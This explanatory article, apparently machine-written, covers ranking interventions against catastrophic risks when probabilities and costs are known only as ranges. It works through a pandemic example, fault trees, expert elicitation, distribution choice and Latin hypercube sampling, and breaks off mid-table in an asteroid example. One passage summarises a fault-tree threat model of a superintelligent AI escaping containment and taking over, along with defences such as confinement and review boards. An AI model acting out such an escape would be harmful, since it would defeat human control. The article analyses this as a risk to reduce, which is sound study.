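# Choosing Interventions Against Catastrophic Risk When Probabilities and Costs Are Known Only as Ranges

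## The choice and the terms needed to state it

Decision analysis is the study of how to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. One of its harder applications is choosing among measures against a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or the impact of a large asteroid. An *intervention* is an action that could lower the probability of the catastrophe compared with the *status quo*, in which nothing new is done. Analysts could rank interventions with a few lines of arithmetic if they had exact figures for the risk and for each intervention's effect and cost. They usually have only ranges, often wide ones, and the best intervention at one point in those ranges may be the worst at another.

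### A small case

Suppose a government wants to lower the chance of a catastrophic pandemic over the next thirty years. The trouble starts if a dangerous virus gets out (the initiating event). Two safeguards then stand in the way. Local health authorities may contain the first outbreak, and if they fail, an international response with vaccines may still stop the spread. Catastrophe follows only if both fail. The figures here are invented: a release has a probability of 0.10, local containment fails in 0.20 of releases, and the international response fails in 0.05 of the outbreaks that get that far. So the probability of catastrophe is

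0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 1,000 chances in a million. Plain multiplication is legitimate because each figure takes the earlier failures as given: the 0.05 is the chance that the international response fails *once local containment has already failed*, which may be quite different from its chance of failing in general.

The three events and the rule for combining them form a *risk model*, a set of events and logical or causal links from which an analyst can compute the probability of catastrophe. The model's numerical inputs, including the effects and costs of the interventions, are its *parameters*.

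Now let the government consider three interventions. Better laboratory safety would cut the chance of a release by 30%, from 0.10 to 0.07. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 0.07 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0007. The *risk reduction* is the probability under the status quo minus the probability with the intervention, here 0.0003, or 300 in a million. Dividing it by the cost gives the *cost-effectiveness*. At $200 million, laboratory safety buys 1.5 chances in a million for each million dollars. The same steps for the other two give this:

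| Intervention | Effect | Cost | Risk reduction (in a million) | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety | Release 30% less likely | $200 million | 300 | 1.5 |
| Outbreak surveillance | Local containment fails 50% less often | $500 million | 500 | 1.0 |
| Vaccine reserve | International response fails 40% less often | $1,000 million | 400 | 0.4 |

Surveillance removes the most risk, and laboratory safety removes the most per dollar. Either way there is a definite order.

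It does not survive the move to ranges. Say the experts will commit themselves only to this much: laboratory safety cuts releases by 10 to 50% and costs $100 to $400 million, surveillance cuts local failures by 25 to 75% and costs $300 to $800 million, and the vaccine reserve cuts international failures by 10 to 70% and costs $500 million to $2 billion. A *parameter set* is one complete assignment of values to all the parameters. Here are two, both inside the ranges, with the three baseline probabilities left as they were:

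| Intervention | First set: effect and cost | Reduction per $1 million | Second set: effect and cost | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety | 40%, $200 million | 2.0 | 15%, $300 million | 0.5 |
| Outbreak surveillance | 40%, $600 million | 0.67 | 60%, $400 million | 1.5 |
| Vaccine reserve | 30%, $1,500 million | 0.2 | 60%, $600 million | 1.0 |

Laboratory safety falls from first to last. The experts gave no reason to favour one set over the other, and there are infinitely many more sets to try. Reaching a recommendation from all of them requires a further rule, called a robustness criterion, and the choice of that rule is open to dispute.

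In this case, an analyst can be badly wrong about how likely the catastrophe is and still rank the interventions correctly. Each intervention cuts one factor of the product by some percentage, so each risk reduction is that percentage of the same total. If the chance of a release were 0.01 instead of 0.10, all three risk reductions would shrink tenfold and their order would not change. This result depends on the form of the model, however, and does not hold in a slightly more complex one.

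### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks a catastrophe into the events that produce it. The analyst starts with the catastrophe, called the "top event", and works downward, identifying the immediate causes of each event. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it do, as with the release and the two failed safeguards. The event above an OR gate occurs if any event below it does. Engineers developed the method for technical systems. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) describes it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and was written partly as a course text.

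The pandemic case acquires an OR gate as soon as someone asks how the virus gets out. It could escape by accident, or somebody could release it on purpose. (An accidental escape does not *cause* a release. It is a release, described more specifically, and that is how the inputs of an OR gate normally relate to the output.) If the two routes are independent and have probabilities *a* and *d*, the probability of a release by at least one of them is

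1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

If accidents have probability *a* = 0.09 and deliberate release has probability *d* = 0.01, the combined probability is 0.0991, close to the old figure. Better laboratory safety now cuts accidents by a third and does not affect deliberate release. It reduces risk by about 297 in a million, or 1.5 per million dollars, and still ranks first. If the two probabilities are swapped, the total probability of catastrophe stays the same, but laboratory safety reduces risk by only about 30 in a million, or 0.15 per million dollars, well behind the other two interventions. The choice therefore depends on how the risk divides between accidents and deliberate release, which the total does not show.

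A fault tree has no natural place for decisions. The usual remedy is the *influence diagram*, a graph in which rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for uncertain events, and diamonds for the value of the outcome to the decision maker. An arrow into an oval means that the event's probability depends on the item at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a rectangle means that the decision maker will know that item before deciding. According to *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, analysts at the Stanford Research Institute first used an influence diagram in 1973, to help the US Defense Intelligence Agency judge whether the Persian Gulf deserved more intelligence resources. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of the paper that introduced the method, presents the diagram as a description that a computer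 can process and a layperson can read.

The two kinds of diagram can easily be combined. In the pandemic case, the analyst draws a rectangle for laboratory safety beside the fault tree and runs an arrow from it to "accidental escape". Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built such a combination for the risk that an AI far more intelligent than humans seizes control. Their tree has six conditions that must all hold, and interventions such as research review boards feed into the model. They assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research, but they expected the diagram to be useful for other purposes, such as showing which early events to watch for. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), treats every cost and probability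 as a quantity with a spread of possible values, and lists the status quo as option 0, with a cost of zero.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Several different things can be uncertain in a model like this, and they call for different treatment.

One kind of uncertainty is chance in the world. Someone who knew that the probability of an accidental escape was exactly 0.09 still would not know whether one would happen. Risk analysts call this *aleatory* uncertainty, and the probabilities inside the risk model express it. Another kind is ignorance of a parameter. The probability might be 0.09 or 0.01, and the experts cannot tell which. The ranges express this ignorance, and research on laboratories can narrow them, but it cannot make a chance event predictable.

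The remaining kind is ignorance of the *causal structure*, meaning which events influence which and through which gates. For example, a virus might spread so fast that local containment never comes into play, or a single political crisis might disable both safeguards at once. The tree would then be wrong, and no choice of numbers within the ranges would correct it. A fault tree contains only the routes to catastrophe that its makers thought of and found credible, so it may always be incomplete. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups both kinds of ignorance under *epistemic* uncertainty, which it divides into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The last two concern structure in the sense used here.

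If an analyst thinks 0.02 and 0.18 are equally likely values for the chance of a release, the average of 0.10 gives the right expected risk reduction for a single decision, provided that the other parameters do not vary with that chance. The range is still worth keeping for two reasons. Research might show which value is right before the money is spent, and the average does not show what could be gained by waiting. More basically, "equally likely" is itself a judgment that the people involved may not share.

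Parties to a decision face *deep uncertainty* when they cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, uses the term more narrowly, for cases where analysts cannot quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. His main example is climate change, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change applies the term to the collapse of West Antarctic ice sheets at more than 3°C of warming. He also argues that if two models of the same situation have completely different implications, probably nobody understands the situation very well, and the truth may resemble neither model. Averaging the two models would not help much with that.

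### Why catastrophes make the problem acute

All of this could arise in choosing between two road-safety schemes, but there the data soon narrow the ranges. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that Barrett and Baum founded, notes in *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction* that there are plenty of records of car crashes but none of a catastrophe severe enough to threaten global civilization.

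The lack of past cases is a bigger problem when probabilities are small. If a catastrophe had an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, a century without it would be 99% likely. At 1 in a million, it would be 99.99% likely. We can therefore infer little from such a century about which probability is right, although one is a hundred times the other. Even at an annual probability of 3%, about one century in twenty would pass without the catastrophe.

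Analysts therefore turn to indirect evidence, above all to near misses. GCRI's work on the probability of nuclear war drew on 60 historical incidents. But near misses inform only the lower part of the tree. In the pandemic case, a list of escapes that local authorities contained would help estimate the first two probabilities. It would provide no evidence on whether the international response would hold, so the range for that parameter would stay as wide as before.

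Understanding the physics of a hazard removes only some of the uncertainty about its risk. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) regard asteroid collision as perhaps the best understood of these risks, because the hazard is a large rock obeying Newtonian mechanics. Yet they report that when Reinhardt and colleagues included the full range of physical factors in 2016, they found that asteroids as small as 300 metres across could cause what the study defined as a cataclysm. Earlier work had put the minimum at a kilometre. The study based its definition on the energy of the impact, and Baum and Barrett consider the effects on human society still unclear.

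### Risk reduction per unit of cost

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would multiply the money value of the catastrophe by the risk reduction and compare the result with the cost. Catastrophes on this scale have no agreed value. Barrett notes that published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, partly because definitions of such a catastrophe differ. He also doubts that the usual "value of a statistical life", the sum that regulators assign to preventing one death, still makes sense when the loss might be civilization.

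The spread is wide enough to reverse the decision in the pandemic case. In the first table's single estimates, laboratory safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.0003 and costs $200 million, so it is worth buying if the catastrophe would cause a loss of more than about $670 billion. If the loss would be $10 billion, the benefit is only $3 million, and the government should buy none of the three interventions. If the loss would be infinite, the government should buy all three, and anything else that lowers the probability at all.

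The *order* of the interventions is another matter. Let *X* be the badness of the catastrophe. Each intervention then achieves

(probability under the status quo − probability with the intervention) × *X* ÷ cost,

and when the analyst divides one intervention's result by another's, *X* cancels. This is why Baum and Barrett, following Barrett, compare interventions by risk reduction per unit of cost. People who disagree wildly about what a catastrophe would cost can still agree that 1.5 chances in a million per million dollars beats 0.4.

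They attach two caveats. The cancelling treats all catastrophes as equally severe, but a vaccine reserve might fail to prevent a catastrophe and still save many people during it. And if *X* is infinite, dividing *X* by *X* has no obvious answer. Barrett himself calls the measure a partial valuation. It ranks interventions without establishing whether even the best of them is worth its price, and it leaves out their other effects, such as catching ordinary outbreaks every year through better surveillance. The ranking still provides most of what is needed by someone who has already decided to spend money on reducing the risk and wants to know where, and it avoids a dispute that nobody is close to settling.

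The whole procedure then runs as follows:

1. Build the risk model and mark where each intervention acts on it.
2. Set a range for every parameter.
3. Draw many parameter sets from the ranges, allowing for parameters that depend on each other, and compute every intervention's result in each set.
4. Choose a robustness criterion and rank the interventions by it.
5. Choose the combination of interventions that fits the budget.
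6. Find out which uncertainties decide the choice, and whether resolving them first would be worth the cost.
7. Repeat the exercise with other plausible causal structures, and again when the structure changes.

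## Building the risk model and setting the ranges

Building a risk model starts with its structure: what counts as the catastrophe, over what period, by which routes it can happen, and which event on those routes each intervention changes. An analyst who collects numbers first soon has some that don't fit the model. ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum's 2016 model of a takeover by artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a good example to follow. Its content is dated, since it predates today's large language models and takes much of its list of ways to build ASI from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the same approach to building a model would still work for any catastrophe.

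### Threshold, period and status quo

The top event needs a definition specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. "A pandemic that kills at least 100 million people within two years" is precise enough. If the definition is only "a catastrophic pandemic", one expert may picture ten million deaths and another a billion, and their probabilities will differ even if they agree on everything about viruses.

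Barrett and Baum deliberately left their threshold open, because it raises moral questions that they did not need to settle to draw the diagram. They made one exception, assuming that losing control to an ASI would be a catastrophe only if the ASI then did something catastrophic. They called this assumption contestable. If losing control itself counted as the catastrophe, the half of their tree that covers what the ASI does afterwards would drop out. Research into giving AIs safe goals acts only on that half, so its risk reduction in the model would fall to zero.

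The period has to be the same for every parameter. In the pandemic case, a 0.10 chance of a release over thirty years corresponds to about 0.0035 a year, if the chance is constant. An expert who answered 0.10 thinking the question was about a single year would imply a probability of 0.96 over the thirty years. The period also limits what an intervention can do. If a vaccine reserve takes ten years to build, it protects people for only twenty of the thirty years, and a 40% effect shrinks to about 27%. Over a five-year period, it would have no effect.

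The status quo is also an option, and it needs its own forecasts and ranges because conditions change even without a new intervention. Over thirty years, laboratories multiply and existing programmes gain or lose funding.

Analysts can also easily confuse the status quo with another baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and its baseline is a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of ASI-PATH.) Comparing today's risk with that baseline shows how much risk AI has added. To find how much risk a new defence would remove, an analyst has to start from today's world, in which attackers already have AI.

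### Routes to the catastrophe and the arrows into them

In ASI-PATH, humans build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. Its successors become superintelligent, gain enough power to dominate the world, and use that power to cause a catastrophe. Preventing any one of the tree's six conditions would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum attached five interventions to the events beneath them:

| Condition for catastrophe | Interventions acting on the events beneath it |
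|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | None |
| Humans build a seed AI | Review boards |
| Containment fails | Review boards, human enhancement, AI confinement, AI enforcement |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely | None |

Review boards would examine research projects and stop or redirect the risky ones. Human enhancement would help people keep pace with an AI that was improving gradually. Confinement means building restrictions into an AI, and enforcement means having some AIs prevent others from gaining dominance. Some rows are empty, and Barrett and Baum did not intend the selection to be complete. No intervention can change whether superintelligence is possible. One might affect deterrence, although Bostrom thought that an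 ASI would be too powerful to deter.

Each condition branches further. A seed AI could be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else, and an emulation is possible only if three steps succeed, from scanning the brain to simulating it. Several branches have an "other" event for routes that nobody has identified. Murray and colleagues leave out the equivalent term for simplicity, which amounts to assuming that the list is complete. Leaving out a route can reverse the ranking of two interventions. For example, a vaccine reserve may work against a virus from an unlisted source, but laboratory safety will not.

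Splitting events into smaller ones makes them easier to judge and shows more precisely where an intervention acts, but Murray and colleagues describe two problems with splitting too far. An expert asked whether a state's hackers could break into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed. If the model splits that question into particular techniques, it will miss some that the expert had tacitly included. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, so that their combined answers describe no coherent attack. Murray and colleagues split events until an expert can estimate each step, and stop earlier where there are data on a step's outcome but not on how it comes about.

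The gates need as much care as the events. In describing ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. Their next sentence restates this with *and*. If each failure had a probability of 0.5 and the two were independent, "or" would give 0.75 and "and" 0.25. (For two gates elsewhere in the model they wrote "AND/OR?" on purpose, because they did not know which was right.)

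An arrow from an intervention to an event represents a parameter, which is how much the intervention changes that event's probability. Barrett and Baum drew separate arrows from review boards to each kind of seed AI project at the bottom of the tree, rather than a single, tidier arrow to "seed AI is created", because the effects could differ. A review board might work well against an AI modelled partly on the brain, which could require a large dedicated project, and badly against one that emerged from existing networks such as the internet.

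How much review boards reduce the total probability depends on the mix of routes, which a single arrow would not show. As an invented example, suppose review boards make the brain-inspired route 50% less likely and the network route 5% less likely, and both routes are rare enough that their probabilities can be added. If the brain-inspired route accounts for 80% of the total, review boards reduce the total by 41%. If it accounts for 20%, they reduce it by 14%. An expert giving one figure for the single arrow would have to guess the effects and the mix together, and the figure would be out of date as soon as the mix changed.

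Safety research alone needs thirty separate arrows, because ASI-PATH has three approaches to making goals safe, and each can fail in five ways during either of two periods. Barrett and Baum did not quantify any of these arrows, but they called doing so an important task for future work.

### Where the ranges come from

Catastrophe models usually need several kinds of evidence in one tree. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, recommends statistical methods where data are plentiful, expert judgement where they are sparse, and scenarios where the uncertainty is deep. In the pandemic case, records can inform the first two probabilities, but the third has to rest on judgement.

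Suppose the records contain ten comparable outbreaks, and local authorities failed to contain two of them. A standard way to turn such counts into a range is to use the *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the analyst considered every probability of failure equally plausible before looking at the records, the resulting distribution has a mean of 0.25. Even ten cases leave a wide range, with 90% of the distribution between about 0.08 and 0.47.

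Calling the outbreaks "comparable" is itself a judgement. If the ten outbreaks were natural and the model concerns an engineered virus, they are only analogues, and the range should be wider than the counts alone would justify, though analysts cannot determine from the records by how much.

For their baselines, Murray and colleagues combine historical rates with case studies and incident reports, then have an expert review every value. They tested this review on a model of ransomware attacks by falsifying three of its twelve probabilities and rewriting the reasons to match. For example, they lowered the attackers' chance of collecting the victim's confidential files from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three changes, and proposed 60% for a probability they had raised from 50% to 85%. His objections are only mildly reassuring, since he knew the model might contain false values and the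 changes were large. A reviewer like this can catch a gross error, but the test does not establish that the ranges have the right width.

Where records run out, analysts ask experts, and how they ask makes a difference. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), following Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Each expert first studies the model and answers alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses the answers, concentrating on the largest disagreements. Each expert gives a second estimate, again alone, and the analysts combine these. For every parameter the experts answer four questions:

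1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The ranges can't be compared without knowing how confident each person is that their range contains the true value. Someone who says "0.1 to 0.4, and I am 70% sure" leaves a 30% chance that the value lies outside the range. If the analyst splits that chance evenly between the two sides, 0.1 and 0.4 become the 15th and 85th percentiles of the distribution.

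Building the model and setting its ranges takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. The researchers named the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical AI could reliably solve, then asked how likely attackers with access to that AI would be to succeed at a given step. Each expert made fifty estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, for a single type of attack. The experts disagreed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than on probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. They also disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

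### Keeping disagreement on the record

The December 2025 method lets experts disagree and keep their first estimates. The analysts preserve the disagreement in the calculation by picking one expert at random for each simulated case and taking every parameter from that expert's distributions. The results are therefore a mixture of the experts' views, and if the experts fall into two camps, the distribution of results can have two peaks.

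Averaging the experts' estimates before calculating the risk can give a different result from calculating it separately for each expert. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and one expert gives each step a 0.1 chance of success while another gives each 0.9. Averaging their estimates for each step gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Calculating the risk separately for each expert gives 0.01 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. The 0.25 is too low as an average of their conclusions, and neither expert's estimates produce it.

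Sometimes experts' estimates should stay separate rather than be combined, even in a mixture. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, warn that experts may differ because they start from different fundamental assumptions, which any merged figure conceals. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, notes that discussion between experts can bring out alternative causal models. If one expert expects local containment to matter and another thinks the virus would spread too fast for it to help, the analyst needs two trees rather than one tree with a wider range.

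### From a range to a distribution

Suppose the experts say only that a probability lies between one in a million and one in a hundred. To compute an average, the analyst must decide how to spread belief over that range, which the two endpoints do not determine.

A *uniform* distribution gives equal weight to equal distances. It looks neutral, but nine-tenths of the distance lies above 0.001, so an analyst who uses it is 90% sure that the probability exceeds one in a thousand. A *log-uniform* distribution gives equal weight to equal ratios. The stretch from one in a million to one in 100,000 gets as much weight as the stretch from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. With *a* for the lower end and *b* for the upper, the means are

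uniform: (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.005

log-uniform: (*b* − *a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*) = 0.009999 ÷ 9.21 ≈ 0.0011.

If the experts add a best guess *m*, more shapes become available. A *triangular* distribution rises in a straight line from *a* to a peak at *m* and falls in a straight line to *b*. Its mean is (*a* + *m* + *b*) ÷ 3. The *PERT* distribution is a beta distribution stretched to fit the range, with mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6, so the best guess counts four times as much as either end. With a best guess of 0.0001, the four compare as follows:

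| Distribution | Mean | Median | Weight below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 10% |
| Triangular, peak at 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 | 18% |
| PERT (beta), peak at 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 | 39% |
| Log-uniform | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 75% |

The result for the triangular distribution may be the most surprising. The experts' best guess was one in 10,000, but the mean is about one in 300 because the long slope on the right puts so much probability near the upper end.

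The choice of distribution can change which intervention looks better, even when the experts' estimates stay the same. Suppose one intervention halves the uncertain probability, and another, at the same cost, halves a separate risk that everyone puts at 0.002. The second reduces risk by 0.001. The expected reduction from the first is 0.0025 with the uniform distribution and 0.0017 with the triangular, which makes it the better choice. With PERT it is only 0.0009, and with log-uniform 0.0005, so the second is better.

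No distribution shape is right for every range. A log-uniform distribution suits a panel that is unsure of the order of magnitude, but it cannot start at zero, and its mean depends heavily on the lower end of the range, which is often the part that experts know least about. If the upper end is one in 100, moving the lower end from one in a million to one in 100 million reduces the log-uniform mean from 0.0011 to 0.0007 and barely changes the uniform mean. The choice hardly matters for narrow ranges. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the uniform mean is 0.30 and the log-uniform mean is 0.29.

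Barrett and Baum caution that when analysts use a uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance, the result depends on how the model divides up the event. If an event has a completely unknown probability, a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 gives it a mean probability of 0.5. If the model instead treats the same event as two steps that must both happen, each with its own independent uniform distribution from 0 to 1, the mean falls to 0.25, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the event.

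Beta distributions are practical for probabilities because they stay between 0 and 1, can skew heavily in either direction, and are easy to update with new counts. Murray and colleagues use them for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities, fitting both to each expert's stated bounds and confidence. They acknowledge that because their experts estimate average values, the method probably understates total risk if a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. They would model such extremes separately.

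An analyst can also keep the *bare interval* instead of choosing a shape. In the example above, the first intervention's risk reduction is then between 0.0000005 and 0.005, and the second's is 0.001. Neither can be ranked above the other unless the decision maker adopts a rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as comparing worst cases. Bare intervals suit experts who can defend only an upper and a lower limit. They also suit coarse scales like that of the UK's National Risk Register, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes as sorting threats into categories of likelihood and impact. A workable compromise is to run the analysis with two or three defensible shapes. If the same intervention comes out best each time, the analyst doesn't need to settle on one of them.

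### Common faults and their signs

Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. Analysts can test for this directly by asking experts questions whose answers the analysts already know. *Expert Status and Performance* describes workshops in which experts answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. If someone gives ten ranges with 90% confidence and only five contain the right answer, the ranges are probably too narrow, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. Without test questions, the clearest sign of overly narrow ranges is that different experts' ranges don't overlap.

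Analysts can also cause this fault. One way to combine experts' opinions is to treat each as a number of failures in a number of trials. If five experts each report "two in ten" and the analyst adds these up to "ten in fifty", the range shrinks to less than half its width, even though all five may have had the same ten outbreaks in mind. Replacing the experts with language models does not solve the problem. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts expressed less uncertainty than human ones, especially about highly capable AI, where there is the least evidence.

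*Anchoring* means staying too close to a figure seen first. Signs of it include best guesses that cluster around a number in the briefing and second-round estimates that converge although nobody's written reasons have changed. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, the IDEA protocol includes interval questions partly to counter such effects, and answering alone at first keeps experts from anchoring on each other. They can still anchor on a shared briefing, however. Murray and colleagues give their experts base rates and past cases, which they need, but this also gives them all the same starting point. An analyst who suspects anchoring could withhold the central figure from half of the panel and compare the two halves' answers.

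An *omitted cost* makes an intervention look better than it is. The vaccine reserve in the first section's example cost $1,000 million. If the vaccines expire and the government has to replace the whole stock twice in thirty years at the same price, the cost rises to $3,000 million and cost-effectiveness falls from 0.4 to 0.13 chances in a million per million dollars. One warning sign is a cost estimate that covers one year when the effect estimate covers thirty. Another is a budget that lists only what the government pays. Barrett and Baum note that regulating ASI research could impede harmless projects, which is a cost to somebody else. The Institute of Medicine committee wants analysts to decide which direct and indirect costs count while formulating the problem, before anyone has a favourite intervention.

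The last fault is an *effect with no named event*, as in "better laboratory safety would cut the risk by 30%". If "the risk" means accidental escapes, the total risk may fall by much less, because it also includes deliberate release, as the first section showed. The analyst can expose the ambiguity by asking whether the 30% would change if deliberate release became more likely. If it would, the figure describes the total and cannot go on the arrow to accidents. Percentages are also easily confused with percentage points. "Ten per cent fewer failures" lowers a failure probability of 0.20 to 0.18, while "ten percentage points fewer" lowers it to 0.10, which is five times the effect.

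## Sampling parameter sets and comparing interventions

Once every parameter has a range and a distribution, the analyst can run the risk model thousands of times with different values and compare the interventions across all the runs.

### One row for each parameter set

The procedure is short:

1. Draw a parameter set, taking each value from that parameter's distribution.
2. Compute the probability of catastrophe under the status quo with those values.
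3. Compute it again for each intervention, changing only the events on which that intervention acts.
4. Work out each intervention's risk reduction and divide it by the cost.
5. Store the parameter values and all the results in one row of a table.
6. Repeat until the table has enough rows, then compare the interventions.

The four rows below cover the pandemic case, with values from the ranges in the first section and the status quo probability held at 1,000 in a million. Each cell gives the effect, the cost, and the risk reduction per $1 million (in chances per million).

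| Row | Laboratory safety | Outbreak surveillance | Vaccine reserve | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35%, $200 million: 1.75 | 45%, $600 million: 0.75 | 60%, $1,500 million: 0.40 | Laboratory safety |
| 2 | 15%, $300 million: 0.50 | 70%, $500 million: 1.40 | 30%, $1,000 million: 0.30 | Surveillance |
| 3 | 45%, $350 million: 1.29 | 30%, $400 million: 0.75 | 20%, $1,800 million: 0.11 | Laboratory safety |
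| 4 | 25%, $150 million: 1.67 | 60%, $750 million: 0.80 | 50%, $800 million: 0.63 | Laboratory safety |

Averaging down a column gives an intervention's mean cost-effectiveness, which is 1.30 for laboratory safety, 0.93 for surveillance and 0.36 for the vaccine reserve. An intervention's *share best* is the fraction of rows, or parameter sets, in which it is the most cost-effective. This is 0.75 for laboratory safety, 0.25 for surveillance and 0 for the vaccine reserve. The two measures give the same ranking here, but they can give different ones, and share best also has critics.

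Keeping the parameter values next to the results takes almost no effort and lets the analyst check what was unusual about row 2, where laboratory safety had its weakest effect and surveillance its strongest.

### Why all the interventions need the same draws

The interventions share some parameters, such as the chance of a release. An analyst who drew new random values for each intervention would be comparing them under different assumptions.

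Suppose the chance of a release is either 0.02 or 0.18, with equal probability, so that the probability of catastrophe is 200 or 1,800 in a million. Intervention A cuts the probability of catastrophe by 30%, and intervention B, at the same cost, cuts it by 25%. A removes 60 or 540 in a million and B removes 50 or 450, so A is better whichever value is true, and its share best is 1. But if each intervention gets its own draw of the release chance, a quarter of the rows pair the low value for A with the high value for B. In those rows B appears to remove 450 in a million and A only 60, so A's share best drops to 0.75. Adding rows does not correct the error, because the share converges to 0.75 instead of 1.

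Separate draws do less harm to the means, which still converge to the right values, but more slowly. With the same draws, A's lead is either 10 or 90 in a million, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 40. With separate draws, the mean lead is still 50 but the standard deviation is 312, so the analyst needs about sixty times as many rows to estimate the mean lead with the same precision.

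Simulation specialists call this reuse of random inputs *common random numbers*. Barrett builds it into his definition of the best option as the one with the highest cost-effectiveness within a given round of the simulation.

### Spreading the draws over the ranges

In plain *Monte Carlo* sampling, the computer draws every row independently. For each parameter, it picks a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the value at that percentile of the parameter's distribution, so 0.37 gives the 37th percentile. The method is simple and works with any model, but *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) points out that independent draws always leave some regions empty and waste points in others, and that new points do not necessarily fill the gaps.

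*Latin hypercube* sampling spreads the draws more evenly. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) describes how to build a sample. To get *N* parameter sets, the analyst divides the scale from 0 to 1 into *N* equal intervals and picks one number at random inside each. The analyst does this separately for every parameter, shuffles each parameter's list, and places the lists side by side as columns, so that each row is one parameter set. Every parameter then has exactly one value in each of its *N* equally likely intervals.

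If every distribution is uniform, the four rows above form a Latin hypercube sample, because each of the six effects and costs has one value in each quarter of its range. Four independent draws would cover all four quarters for a single parameter only 9% of the time, and for all six parameters less than once in a million attempts.

How much Latin hypercube sampling helps depends on the model. Lin and Tang give a 1979 theorem that applies when the result only ever rises, or only ever falls, as any one parameter increases. Under that condition, a Latin hypercube mean is at least as precise as a mean from the same number of independent draws. The cost-effectiveness figures in the pandemic case meet the condition. A later theorem shows that, in large samples, Latin hypercube sampling removes the variance that comes from parameters acting one at a time and leaves the variance that comes from their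 combinations. For example, if the result is the product of two parameters, each uniform between 0 and 1, six-sevenths of the variance comes from the parameters singly. A thousand Latin hypercube rows then give about the same precision as seven thousand independent ones.

*Refined Stratified Sampling for efficient Monte Carlo based uncertainty quantification* (2015) adds that the gain is not guaranteed for every model and sample size, but it does appear once the rows far outnumber the parameters. In a small sample, unrelated parameters can also look related by chance. Lin and Tang show a five-row example in which the values of two parameters lie roughly along a diagonal. In the pandemic case, such an accident could pair every strong effect with a high cost. The analyst also has to choose the number of rows in advance, because adding a fifth row to a four-row sample would mean dividing each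 range into fifths instead of quarters. The basic recipe treats the parameters as independent, and *Least Squares Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2017) notes that correlated parameters need a modified version.

### Asteroid tracking against stockpiled food

Barrett's 2017 article gives a complete example that uses 10,000 Latin hypercube samples to compare a programme to track and redirect asteroids with a stockpile of food for all of humanity. He calls the models notional and did not try to use the latest astronomical data, so the results are not a guide to actual spending, but the models are simple enough to check by hand.

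In Barrett's model, three hazards can cause a global catastrophe. He assumes that an object at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in 300,000 years. For "visible" objects, which telescopes can track long in advance, he counts only the 15% that astronomers had not yet found. For dark comets, which reflect so little light that they might not be seen until they were already on their way, he multiplies the rate by a factor between 0 and 4. He then multiplies both rates by a further factor between 0.5 and 2 because the impact record is uncertain.

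| Hazard | Annual probability of global catastrophe | Mean (in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | Triangular(0.5, 1, 2) × 0.15 × 1/300,000 | 0.58 |
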